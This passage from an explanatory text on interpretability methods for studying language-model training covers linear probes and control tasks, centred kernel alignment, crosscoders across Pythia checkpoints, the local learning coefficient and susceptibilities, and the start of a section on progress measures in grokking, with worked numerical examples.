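| Near chance | Accurate | The new probe had too little training data |

A researcher can distinguish the two explanations in the second row by keeping *w* and refitting only *b*. If accuracy recovers, the direction still works and only the threshold was wrong.

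### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may succeed because of what it learns from the labels, even if the model has not organized the information usefully. He et al. tested simple verb agreement with 320 prompts in Pythia-6.9B, whose vectors each have 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with that many weights can nearly always fit any labels for 320 vectors, even random labels, so only its accuracy on held-out prompts is informative.

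If a noun such as "keys" appears in both the training and test prompts, a probe can score well on held-out prompts by memorizing that the word is plural. To prevent this, He and colleagues kept all prompts with the same noun, singular or plural, on the same side of each split. They also trained the same classifier on random vectors and on lists of the words in each prompt, and accuracy stayed near chance in both cases.

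Hewitt and Liang proposed a more general check in 2019, called a control task. The researcher gives each noun a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict that label in new sentences containing the noun. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorizing which label goes with each noun. If a probe scores 97% on grammatical number and 90% on random labels, memorization could explain most of its success. It makes sense to run the control at every checkpoint, because memorizing the labels may get easier as the model learns to tell nouns apart.

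### Centred kernel alignment

Similarity indices compare whole sets of activations without any labels. A common one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The researcher runs the same prompts through both checkpoints and puts the vectors in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per prompt. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

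In the example, XᵀY has entries 0, 4, 4 and 0, so the top of the fraction is 32. XᵀX and YᵀY each have entries 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the bottom is √32 · √32 = 32, and CKA is 1. CKA depends only on how the prompts relate to one another at each checkpoint, so rotating the vectors does not change it. It can therefore also compare models trained from different seeds, or models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

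CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, so it can hide an important change. Suppose one coordinate encodes the nearer noun's grammatical number as 10 or −10 at both checkpoints. The subject's number has no effect on the vectors at the first checkpoint, but at the second it adds 3 or −3 in a separate coordinate. A probe for the subject's number would go from chance to perfect accuracy, yet CKA between the checkpoints is 0.996.

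CKA can also be low when probes recover the same information at both checkpoints. Suppose the nearer noun has strength 10 and the subject has strength 1 at one checkpoint, and these strengths are reversed at the other. Probes can then recover both nouns perfectly at both checkpoints, although CKA is only 0.02.

Using too few prompts raises the CKA score. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, CKA is about *d* / (*d* + *n*), where *d* is the length of each vector and *n* is the number of prompts. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, that gives 0.80 for 500 prompts and 0.09 for 20,000. Shuffling the order of the prompts at one checkpoint and computing CKA again gives a better baseline, because real activations are not random like these vectors.

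### Most of the variation may not affect the prediction

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an activation a model needs. They studied seven models, including three from the Pythia family, at eight checkpoints each. They split the activations into components using four standard methods and searched for a small set of components that would preserve a chosen target. They then put the reduced activations back into the model and measured the effect on its predictions.

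| What the selected components had to preserve | Share of components kept | Accuracy lost | Error in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 73.0% | 0.37 points | 0.215 |
| The output of a trained linear map followed by the model's own output layer | 83.4% | 0.47 points | 0.270 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 points | 0.959 |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1. In the last row, the reduced activations were barely closer to the originals than the average was, yet the model's accuracy hardly changed. Most of the variation that CKA measures therefore had little effect on these predictions.

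The gap between 73.0% and 6.6% depends partly on the set-up. Bernas and colleagues applied the same penalty for keeping components in every row, although the targets are in different units, so it was stricter for some rows than for others. They also used one position from each text. If they replaced only the vector at that position, later layers could still get information from the rest of the text.

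### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Probes require the researcher to choose what to look for, and CKA does not show what has changed. Crosscoders are meant to avoid both problems. They extend the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints, so researchers don't have to match features across separate dictionaries afterwards.

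To train one, researchers run the same text through every checkpoint *c* and collect the vectors x(c) at the same token and layer. In its basic form, the crosscoder then computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E(c) · x(c) + b)

x̂(c) = Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ(c) + b(c)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on that token, E(c) is a learned matrix, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. All checkpoints share the strengths, but each has its own direction dᵢ(c) for every feature. A feature can therefore rotate during training and keep its place in the dictionary. The loss is

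Σ_c ‖x(c) − x̂(c)‖² + λ · Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ · ‖dᵢ(c)‖.

The first part penalizes errors in the reconstructed activations. The second penalizes using many features and pushes dᵢ(c) towards zero at checkpoints where feature *i* is not useful.

The **relative decoder norm** uses this to show where a feature is present. For checkpoints 1 and 2, it is

‖dᵢ(2)‖ / (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖).

A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it belongs to the later one. If the lengths are 0.2 and 0.6, the value is 0.75.

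A feature can be present without affecting the model's output on the task, so researchers also measure its **indirect effect**, which is how far the logit difference falls when they zero-ablate the feature.

### From word pieces to grammatical classes

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, combined these ideas to study subject-verb agreement in three models with about 1 billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations changed sharply. For Pythia-1B, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These figures match steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 if each step is counted as exactly 2 million tokens, so the last is probably the final checkpoint, which was trained on 300 billion tokens.

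They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. To compare a feature's importance across checkpoints, they used gradients to estimate its indirect effect at each one, then divided each absolute value by the sum of the absolute values. They call this share the relative indirect effect. The table shows the relative indirect effects of four features in Pythia-1B.

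| What the feature responds to | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the important features often responded to particular words or word pieces, while later ones responded more often to whole classes of words. The features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for a single language were replaced by features that respond to the same kind of word in several languages. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to share more of their important features than Hindi or Arabic did. Most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages responded to punctuation or brackets.

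Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them most, which they acknowledge is subjective. They also checked their measure, the relative indirect effect, by removing important features one at a time. On one agreement task, comparing Pythia at steps 64 and 512, it had a rank correlation of 0.934 with the results, compared with 0.316 for the relative decoder norm. This is good evidence that the gradient estimates work, but the estimates and the removal results measure the same thing, so the check doesn't test the labels.

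The shares use absolute values, so a feature whose effect goes from −0.4 to 0.4 has a share of 0.5 at both checkpoints. The signed effects are worth reporting too because they show the change in sign.

### When features appear in Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including 20 from before step 10,000. Some features were already present in the random initial weights. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000 and lasted. The same pattern appeared with two other seeds and a different collection of text.

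They also report that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, with the directions before and after nearly at right angles. The result covers features that formed during training, most of which barely existed before that point, so the apparent turn could simply be the features forming. Their crosscoder keeps a small vector for an inactive feature, and the direction of that vector may mean little. After step 1,000 the features rotated more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from early in this period.

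More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues asked a language model to rate 100 features for complexity, and the correlation between rating and peak time was 0.31. Complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens starts to repeat, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads much earlier in most Pythia models, soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000.

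These dates may conflict less than they seem to, because a dictionary can represent one concept with several features. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to repeated text, each active during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features, although after step 2,000 almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint. A researcher who dated only the last of the three would conclude that the model had learned to handle repetition much later than it did. Repeating the analysis with a smaller dictionary would help catch this mistake.

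One test of whether the features matter used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and the features with the largest effect changed during training. Removing a few dozen of them disrupted subject-verb agreement. But on the name task, keeping only the most important features did not restore performance, which suggests that a small set of features can be necessary for a task but not sufficient.

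### Features created by the training of the dictionary

The penalty in the crosscoder's loss can make a feature look new when it is not. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on some token and its true length at an early checkpoint is 0.1. If the crosscoder gives it length *d*, that checkpoint adds

(0.1 − d)² + λ · d

to the loss. The best choice is d = 0.1 − λ/2, or zero if λ is 0.2 or more. The feature would then seem to appear only later, although the early model had a weak version of it. Its measured indirect effect at the early checkpoint would also be zero, so looking at effects as well as lengths would not reveal the mistake.

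*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) documents this problem by comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version. Many features that seemed unique to the chat model were artefacts of the penalty. Some were also useful in the base model but had been shrunk to zero there, and others duplicated information that the dictionary stored in other features for the base model. Both problems nearly disappeared with BatchTopK, a method that limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength.

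That comparison did not involve pretraining checkpoints, but Bayazit and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, so some of their checkpoint-specific features could be artefacts. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty that levels off for strong features but still affects weak ones, for which it is hardest to tell when they formed.

The crosscoder also computes its shared feature strengths from all the checkpoints together, so the final model helps determine which features are active when the crosscoder rebuilds an early activation. A feature could seem to exist early merely because something in the early activations correlates with what the final model computes. Training a dictionary on the early checkpoint alone and looking for a similar feature would help check for this.

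Early checkpoints can also look better reconstructed than they are. Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia-1B's activations with the crosscoder's version and measured how much the loss rose. It rose by 0.03 nats at step 512, 0.16 at step 2,000 and 0.54 at the end. They point out that the early model's loss was already high, so it had less to lose. It is better to compare the increase with the damage from removing the activations altogether. In this invented example, the early reconstruction is much worse despite its smaller increase in loss:

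| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 6.00 | 2.90 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 6.03 | 3.44 |
| Loss with average activations | 6.05 | 8.00 |
| Share of the damage avoided | 40% | 89% |

### Following the readout through its weights

He et al. found their readout features by training crosscoders on the rows of the readout rather than on activations, using 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. This method covers the whole vocabulary and needs no text.

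One study combined six measures, including how far the features rotated and how much their lengths changed, to find when the readout changed most. It then shifted each measure in time at random to estimate how often all six would peak together by chance. Pythia's reorganization between about steps 512 and 1,600 stood out at all three model sizes. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it was not clearly stronger than chance would produce (*p* = 0.12).

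Without using the dictionary, He and colleagues also tested whether probes on the readout rows of Pythia-160M could identify 35 categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 49.9% with random weights (chance is 50%) to 87.4% at the end of training. Most categories improved fastest between steps 128 and 1,000. Word length, frequency and similar properties did not explain the result. This makes it more likely that the early reorganization is real and not a product of the crosscoder.

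Findings about when individual features emerge and fade are less certain. Nearly all features persisted in Pythia-6.9B, while most emerged late in OLMo-2-7B, but these proportions changed with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. They also depend on which checkpoints are included. In Pythia-1B, early-fading features nearly disappeared from the results when the choice of checkpoints changed.

The readout experiments also show how hard it is to correct for a change of coordinates, since an alignment that looks good overall may be useless for a particular task. On verb agreement, the step-1,000 vectors of Pythia-1B gave 80.0% accuracy with the readout from that step and 92.5% with the final one. He and colleagues then rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. If the two readouts had differed only by a rotation, accuracy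 would have returned to 80.0%. They chose the rotation to fit the whole vocabulary, so it could easily misalign the one direction that separates "is" from "are".

### Do models learn skills in the same order?

Researchers can avoid the coordinate problem when comparing model families by first comparing tasks within each model. Liu and colleagues did this to test their implicit curriculum hypothesis, that models learn skills in a similar order and learn the parts of a task before the whole. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

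Pythia, OLMo and two models from the LLM360 project learned tasks in a similar order. Copying and simple questions about who a pronoun refers to came first, followed by changing letter case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder and combined tasks came last.

In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved finding the first letter of a word. The 54 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because ties count as successes and the checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart. If a model learned the combined task shortly before its parts, they could all first appear at the same checkpoint and be counted as a success.

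Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's representations could predict when it learns a task. They gave each task a function vector, the average activation on prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted a combined task's learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Across nine models, the average *R*² was between 0.68 and 0.84, and the predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average.

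Using only the simple tasks raised the average error in every model, by 13.5 points overall, but *R*² improved in two of them. This can happen because *R*² here is a squared correlation, which doesn't depend on the height of the curve. If true accuracy goes from 20% to 50% to 80% and the prediction goes from 10% to 20% to 30%, *R*² is 1 despite an average error of 30 points. Most learning curves rise, so even an unrelated task's curve may correlate well. The average curve of all the other tasks would be a sensible baseline.

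The method also can't forecast a skill that a model does not yet have, because it needs correct answers to build the function vector and the other tasks' learning curves over the same period. Its success suggests that tasks with similar representations tend to develop together, but not that the similarity causes the timing. For instance, two tasks that both involve French could have similar vectors and similar curves because both depend on how much French is in the training data.

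## Tracking the shape of the loss landscape

Probes, similarity indices and crosscoders all compare activations. Another approach is to change a checkpoint's weights slightly and measure how much the loss rises. A tiny change in some directions can raise the loss sharply, while a much larger change in others barely affects it. Researchers call the loss landscape around a checkpoint degenerate if many changes leave the loss almost the same. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the landscape is. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

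### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², which is lowest at zero. For a small tolerance ε, the weights with loss at most ε run from −√ε to √ε, a width of 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4).

| | Loss *w*² | Loss 100*w*² | Loss *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width at ε = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Width at ε = 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
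| Width shrinks by a factor of | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The LLC is the exponent. With many weights, the width becomes a volume, and for small ε

volume ≈ c · ε^λ,

sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). Here λ is the LLC and *c* is a constant. The steeper loss 100*w*² has the same LLC as *w*², because multiplying the loss by a constant changes the width but not how fast it shrinks.

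A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If the loss is a sum of terms that share no weights, their LLCs add, so *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The maximum for a model with *d* weights is *d*/2. Two weights that matter only through their sum, as in (*u* + *v*)², together have an LLC of 1/2, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

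More familiar measures of flatness use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of functions with the same Hessian at zero but different LLCs. All second derivatives of *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ and *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ are zero there, but the LLC is 1/2 for the first function and 1/4 for the second.

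### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Measuring a volume in millions of dimensions is impractical, so researchers sample weights near the checkpoint and average their loss. The usual estimator is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of ℓ(w) over the samples − ℓ(w\*)),

where *w*\* is the checkpoint's weights, ℓ is the average loss on *n* training examples, and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. Only the product *nβ* matters. The sampler draws weights *w* with probability proportional to

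exp(−nβ · ℓ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖²),

where ‖*w* − *w*\*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint and γ, the localization strength, controls how strongly the sampler stays nearby.

In the one-weight examples, the estimator gives exactly 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴ when γ is zero. To draw the samples, most studies use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise. Each run, or chain, starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

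change in w = −(η/2) · (nβ · ∇ℓ(w) + γ · (w − w\*)) + noise,

where η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the gradient on a small batch, and the noise has variance η in every coordinate. (Hoogland and colleagues print this update without the minus sign, which would push the weights towards higher loss.)

For their two-layer language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with η = 0.001, γ = 100 and *nβ* = 21.7. This took about 200 GPU-hours. They reused the same batches and noise at every checkpoint so differences in the estimates would come mainly from changes in the model.

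These settings affect how to interpret the estimate. With γ = 100 and *nβ* = 21.7, the estimate is 0.15 for the loss *w*² and 0.49 for 100*w*², even though the true LLC is 0.5 for both because it doesn't depend on steepness. It makes sense to compare estimates only when the settings are identical, and not to read them as a count of parameters.

### How a bad setting shows

The best check is to plot the running estimate against the number of sampling steps for every chain. Hoogland and colleagues describe three common failures:

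| What the plot shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The estimate explodes | The gradient term is too large, so the updates are unstable |
| The estimate is still climbing when the chain ends | The step size is too small |
| The estimate is negative | Localization is too weak, and the chain has reached weights with lower loss than the checkpoint |

LLC estimates can be negative, although a true LLC can't, because the theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum. A model in the middle of training generally isn't at one, so weights with lower loss are often nearby. Hoogland and colleagues found that strong enough localization gave stable estimates throughout training, but they consider the reason an open problem.

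They advise making the step size just large enough for the estimate to settle, and γ as small as possible without letting the chain escape. They also recommend checking the settings at early checkpoints, where chains may diverge even if they behave well at the end of training. The right values vary a lot between models. Five toy experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003.

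### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only model (about 3 million parameters) for 50,000 steps. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Stage ends at step | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
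|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | To use position, and common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing they could identify |

Removing positional information made no difference until about step 900, then began to hurt performance, which fits the first boundary well. The previous-token heads fit the stages less closely, because their attention to the previous token had already begun to rise in the second stage and kept rising through the fourth. The heads that later formed the induction circuit also began to read from one another's outputs in the second stage, before the attention patterns were clear.

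The LLC starts to fall at the step 6,500 boundary and to rise again at the step 8,500 boundary. At steps 900 and 17,000, it rises both before and after the boundary, so the researchers had to decide how flat the curve must be to count as a boundary. The result also depends on the smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints. Even so, all five runs, each with a different seed, went through the first four stages. The fifth stage split into more parts in three of the runs.

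### When loss and coefficient both fall

The third stage is the most interesting, because the model's predictions improved while its LLC went down. In singular learning theory, the preferred solution for a Bayesian learner with *n* examples is approximately the one with the lowest free energy:

free energy = n · loss + λ · ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but an LLC higher by 10. The simpler solution is favored when there are few examples, and the more accurate one is favored above about 9,100 examples, where 0.01*n* exceeds 10 ln *n*. This could explain sudden changes that lower the loss and raise the LLC.

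This trade-off can't explain why the model reaches the third stage only after step 6,500, because a solution with both lower loss and lower LLC is better for any number of examples. Gradient descent also isn't Bayesian learning, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy. They leave the falling LLC as an open problem.

A fall of 1.57 is also small compared with the earlier rises, though it is unlikely to be noise because it appeared in all five runs. Their second experiment shows a clearer fall. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Its LLC rose by 170 over the first two stages and then fell by 56 over the next two, while the loss fell by only 0.12. During the fall in LLC, many weights in the final normalization layer shrank to zero. The output then no longer depended on many other weights, which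 would lower the LLC. In this model, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and its largest eigenvalue revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

### One head at a time

A single number for the whole model can't show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues adapted the estimator in two ways. For a **weight-refined** coefficient, they sample only one head's weights and keep the rest of the model fixed. For a **data-refined** coefficient, they measure the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. They can also combine the two.

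The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is defined by how much the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks when the tolerance on the loss is halved. Each halving divides the volume by 2^λ, so a head with an LLC of 10 keeps only about a thousandth of its acceptable settings each time. The higher a head's LLC, the more precisely its weights must be specified to improve the loss.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the 16 heads of the same kind of two-layer model. The heads' curves began close together and then separated. A clustering algorithm that used only the curves grouped the heads in the same way as a classification by function. The groups were previous-token heads, induction heads, current-token heads (which attend to their own position) and multigram heads, the category for the rest. Most multigram heads help predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that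 may have gaps, such as "keep … in mind".

In the second layer, the multigram heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have higher coefficients, while induction heads and bracket-matching heads had lower ones. This fits the idea that the coefficient measures how long a description of the head would be. The agreement between clusters and types is less impressive than it would be in a large model, though, because each layer has only eight heads and one of the types is a catch-all.

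In a more demanding test, the data-refined coefficient led to a new prediction about a head, and ablation supported it. The two induction heads, L1H6 and L1H7, had almost equal coefficients on ordinary text, but L1H6's was much higher on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that L1H6 specialized in the kind of repetition found in code. They then removed each head in turn. The predictions that worsened most without L1H6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without L1H7.

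#### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues used the same method to look for cooperation between layers. A one-layer model can learn simple multigrams, but longer ones may need heads in different layers to work together. To estimate how much each head's weights encode about simple multigrams, the researchers measured the head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model.

These coefficients resembled the ordinary ones early in training and began to diverge from them around the third stage. They fell for the first-layer multigram heads, while for the second-layer heads they rose and then fell slightly late in training. A fall was expected for heads that took on other functions, such as induction, but was surprising for the first-layer multigram heads. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that multigram heads in both layers form a circuit that handles more complex sequences.

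They report support from other interpretability methods. On their own, the coefficients show only that the heads became less constrained by one kind of text, which can suggest a circuit but not identify its steps. If the heads were losing memorized sequences during the third stage, the finding may also help explain why the whole model's LLC fell then, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Susceptibilities

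Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, go further and connect each head to single tokens. They sample weights near a checkpoint and ask whether the changes to a head that raise the loss in general also raise the loss on a particular token. The head's susceptibility for that token is

χ = −Cov(rise in average loss from changing the head, loss on the token − average loss).

Suppose three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats, and the loss on "ley" after "Durs" by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The loss on "ley" rises faster than the average loss, so the covariance is positive and χ is negative, at −0.027. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head helping to predict the token, and a positive value as the head suppressing it. They apply these labels after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

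The researchers computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text and used principal component analysis to look for patterns. The first component separated the starts of words from the ends and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. In all four training runs, the second component separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from the other 11.

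Chance is unlikely to explain the result across four runs. But the second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers also recognized the circuit because earlier work had already identified it, so an unknown circuit would be harder to find this way. Susceptibilities correlated very little with the effects of ablation on individual tokens. Baker and colleagues see this as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information, but it could also mean that they are a poor guide to what a head does for a given prediction.

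Later work maps tokens by their susceptibilities. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives every token 16 coordinates, one per head, and reduces them to a map that places similar tokens close together. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) does the same with 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and finds clusters for sentence openings, mathematics and code, among others. It reports that this structure persists in larger models. The maps are useful for generating ideas, but the mapping method can distort distances and cluster shapes, so a cluster alone does not establish a mechanism.

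### Does the coefficient detect new circuits?

The studies by Hoogland, Wang and Baker share many researchers, several of them at the research organization Timaeus, so tests by other people are especially useful. A 2026 forum post describes one such test on a tiny network that has to pass several features through two dimensions. In the textbook case, the network stays on a loss plateau and then leaves it abruptly, as the effective rank of its weight matrix (roughly, the number of dimensions in use) rises from about 1.81 to 2.

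The post reports three results:

1. Only about a quarter of 20 seeds had this clean plateau and jump. When they did, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.
2. The higher LLC coincided with the late jump in rank, not with the first appearance of features at around step 700.
3. With denser inputs, the network kept just two features and had no such jump. The LLC nevertheless drifted about three times as much during training as in the standard set-up.

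The author concludes that the LLC can help confirm a change found by other means but is unreliable on its own. The third result supports this most strongly, because it shows that a large change in the LLC need not mean that a circuit has suddenly formed. It doesn't show that the LLC changes when nothing forms, since the network still had to learn two features. Denser inputs may also change the scale of the loss, which affects the LLC estimate.

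Hoogland and colleagues look for places where the curve levels off, not for the total drift, so the post also does not test their method directly. The results come from a toy network, and the finding about clean jumps is based on about five runs. They are still a good reason to run several seeds and include a control in which no sudden change should occur.

### Larger models

*From Global to Local* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for samplers, described uses of the LLC in language models of up to 100 million parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a version of SGLD that adapts its step sizes. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) note that this work reached Pythia-6.9B, and that other researchers have applied susceptibilities to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores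 a language model's answers. They add that none of these studies had an independently identified circuit to compare with the results.

Ji and colleagues used interventions to find 26 heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B that help close nested brackets. They then measured the loss landscape around all 144 of the model's heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints.

#### The sampler goes too far

They first found a problem with the standard estimator. They defined a region in which the model makes nearly the same predictions as the original, with a loss within 0.1 nats and accuracy within two percentage points. With γ = 100, the value Hoogland and colleagues used, none of 48 chains ended inside this region. At the smaller of two step sizes, a typical chain moved the weights by about three times their usual size.

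At least 21 of 24 estimates were negative. In one test on the finished model, the average loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81 nats during sampling, so the sampler was in effect training the model on the test batch. Keeping the chains inside the region required a γ of about 700,000, so strong that the loss hardly affected where they went.

This doesn't invalidate the five stages, which come from a different model with other settings and stable estimates. But with γ = 100, the noise alone moves an otherwise unconstrained weight by about 0.1, which is probably large for that model too. Its LLC curve may show how the model responds to fairly large disturbances, rather than measure the landscape right around the checkpoint. The curve could still be a useful signal of development.

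#### Curvature and importance

Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing small random changes directly and discarding any that left the region. Inside the region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. The correction for higher-order terms, such as the *w*⁴ in the first example, was typically about 0.03% of it. The theoretical advantage of the LLC over curvature therefore made little practical difference at this scale. Hoogland and colleagues' negative result for the Hessian does not necessarily conflict with this, because they tested only two summaries of the Hessian, both dominated by the steepest directions.

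Ji and colleagues then asked whether the loss landscape around a component changes when that component's importance changes. They measured importance by zero ablation and compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

| Measure of the landscape | Correlation with changes in importance |
|---|---|
| Total curvature, all components | 0.51 |
| Number of constrained directions, components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
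| Number of constrained directions, circuit components | 0.09 |

Pairing each component's curvature with the *median* component's importance still gave 0.50, so most of the agreement in the first figure came from a trend shared by the whole model. The number of constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure, barely followed the growth of the circuit.

A flat LLC curve doesn't show that a head has stopped becoming more important. If a component's contribution to the output becomes ten times larger, removing it does more damage, but the same directions in its weights matter as before. In a one-weight example, the loss goes from *w*² to 100*w*², and the LLC stays at 1/2.

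These results cover one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, estimates made inside the region ranked components in roughly the same order as ablation (correlation 0.64). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Ji and colleagues got better results from a much simpler measurement, in which they scaled each component's output slightly up or down and recorded how much the predictions changed. Changes in this measure correlated at 0.97 with changes in importance, and once they accounted for it, total curvature added almost nothing. For a behaviour that researchers can already test, intervening on the heads directly is easier and more reliable.

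The LLC is more promising as a way to find changes that nobody has thought to test for, as it did with the two induction heads. It would be especially useful if it gave advance warning, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

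## Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

A measure built for one known computation can show more than a general one such as the LLC, because the researcher knows what to look for. Researchers have used such measures to ask whether a sudden change in behaviour means a sudden change inside the model. They call a quantity a progress measure if it changes steadily before the behaviour jumps. The clearest examples come from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

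### A steady margin and a sudden rise in accuracy

Suppose a model's average logit difference on a test set rises at a constant rate, from −5 at step 0 to 5 at step 20,000. The logit differences for individual prompts form a bell curve around the average, and the model gets a prompt right when that prompt's logit difference is above zero.

| Step | Average logit difference | Accuracy if the standard deviation is 0.5 | Accuracy if it is 2.5 |
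|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0% | 2% |
| 5,000 | −2.5 | 0% | 16% |
| 8,000 | −1 | 2% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12,000 | 1 | 98% | 66% |
| 15,000 | 2.5 | 100% | 84% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 100% | 98% |

Nearly all of the rise happens within 4,000 steps when the prompts are similar, but the same rise takes all 20,000 steps when they vary more. The model improves at the same rate in both cases, so a test set made from a single template may show a sharper jump than a varied one.

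Plotting the logit difference would show the steady progress here. Such progress is harder to find when the loss also stays flat and then drops, because loss has no pass threshold that could explain the sudden change.

### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on tasks such as arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network was doing during the delay.

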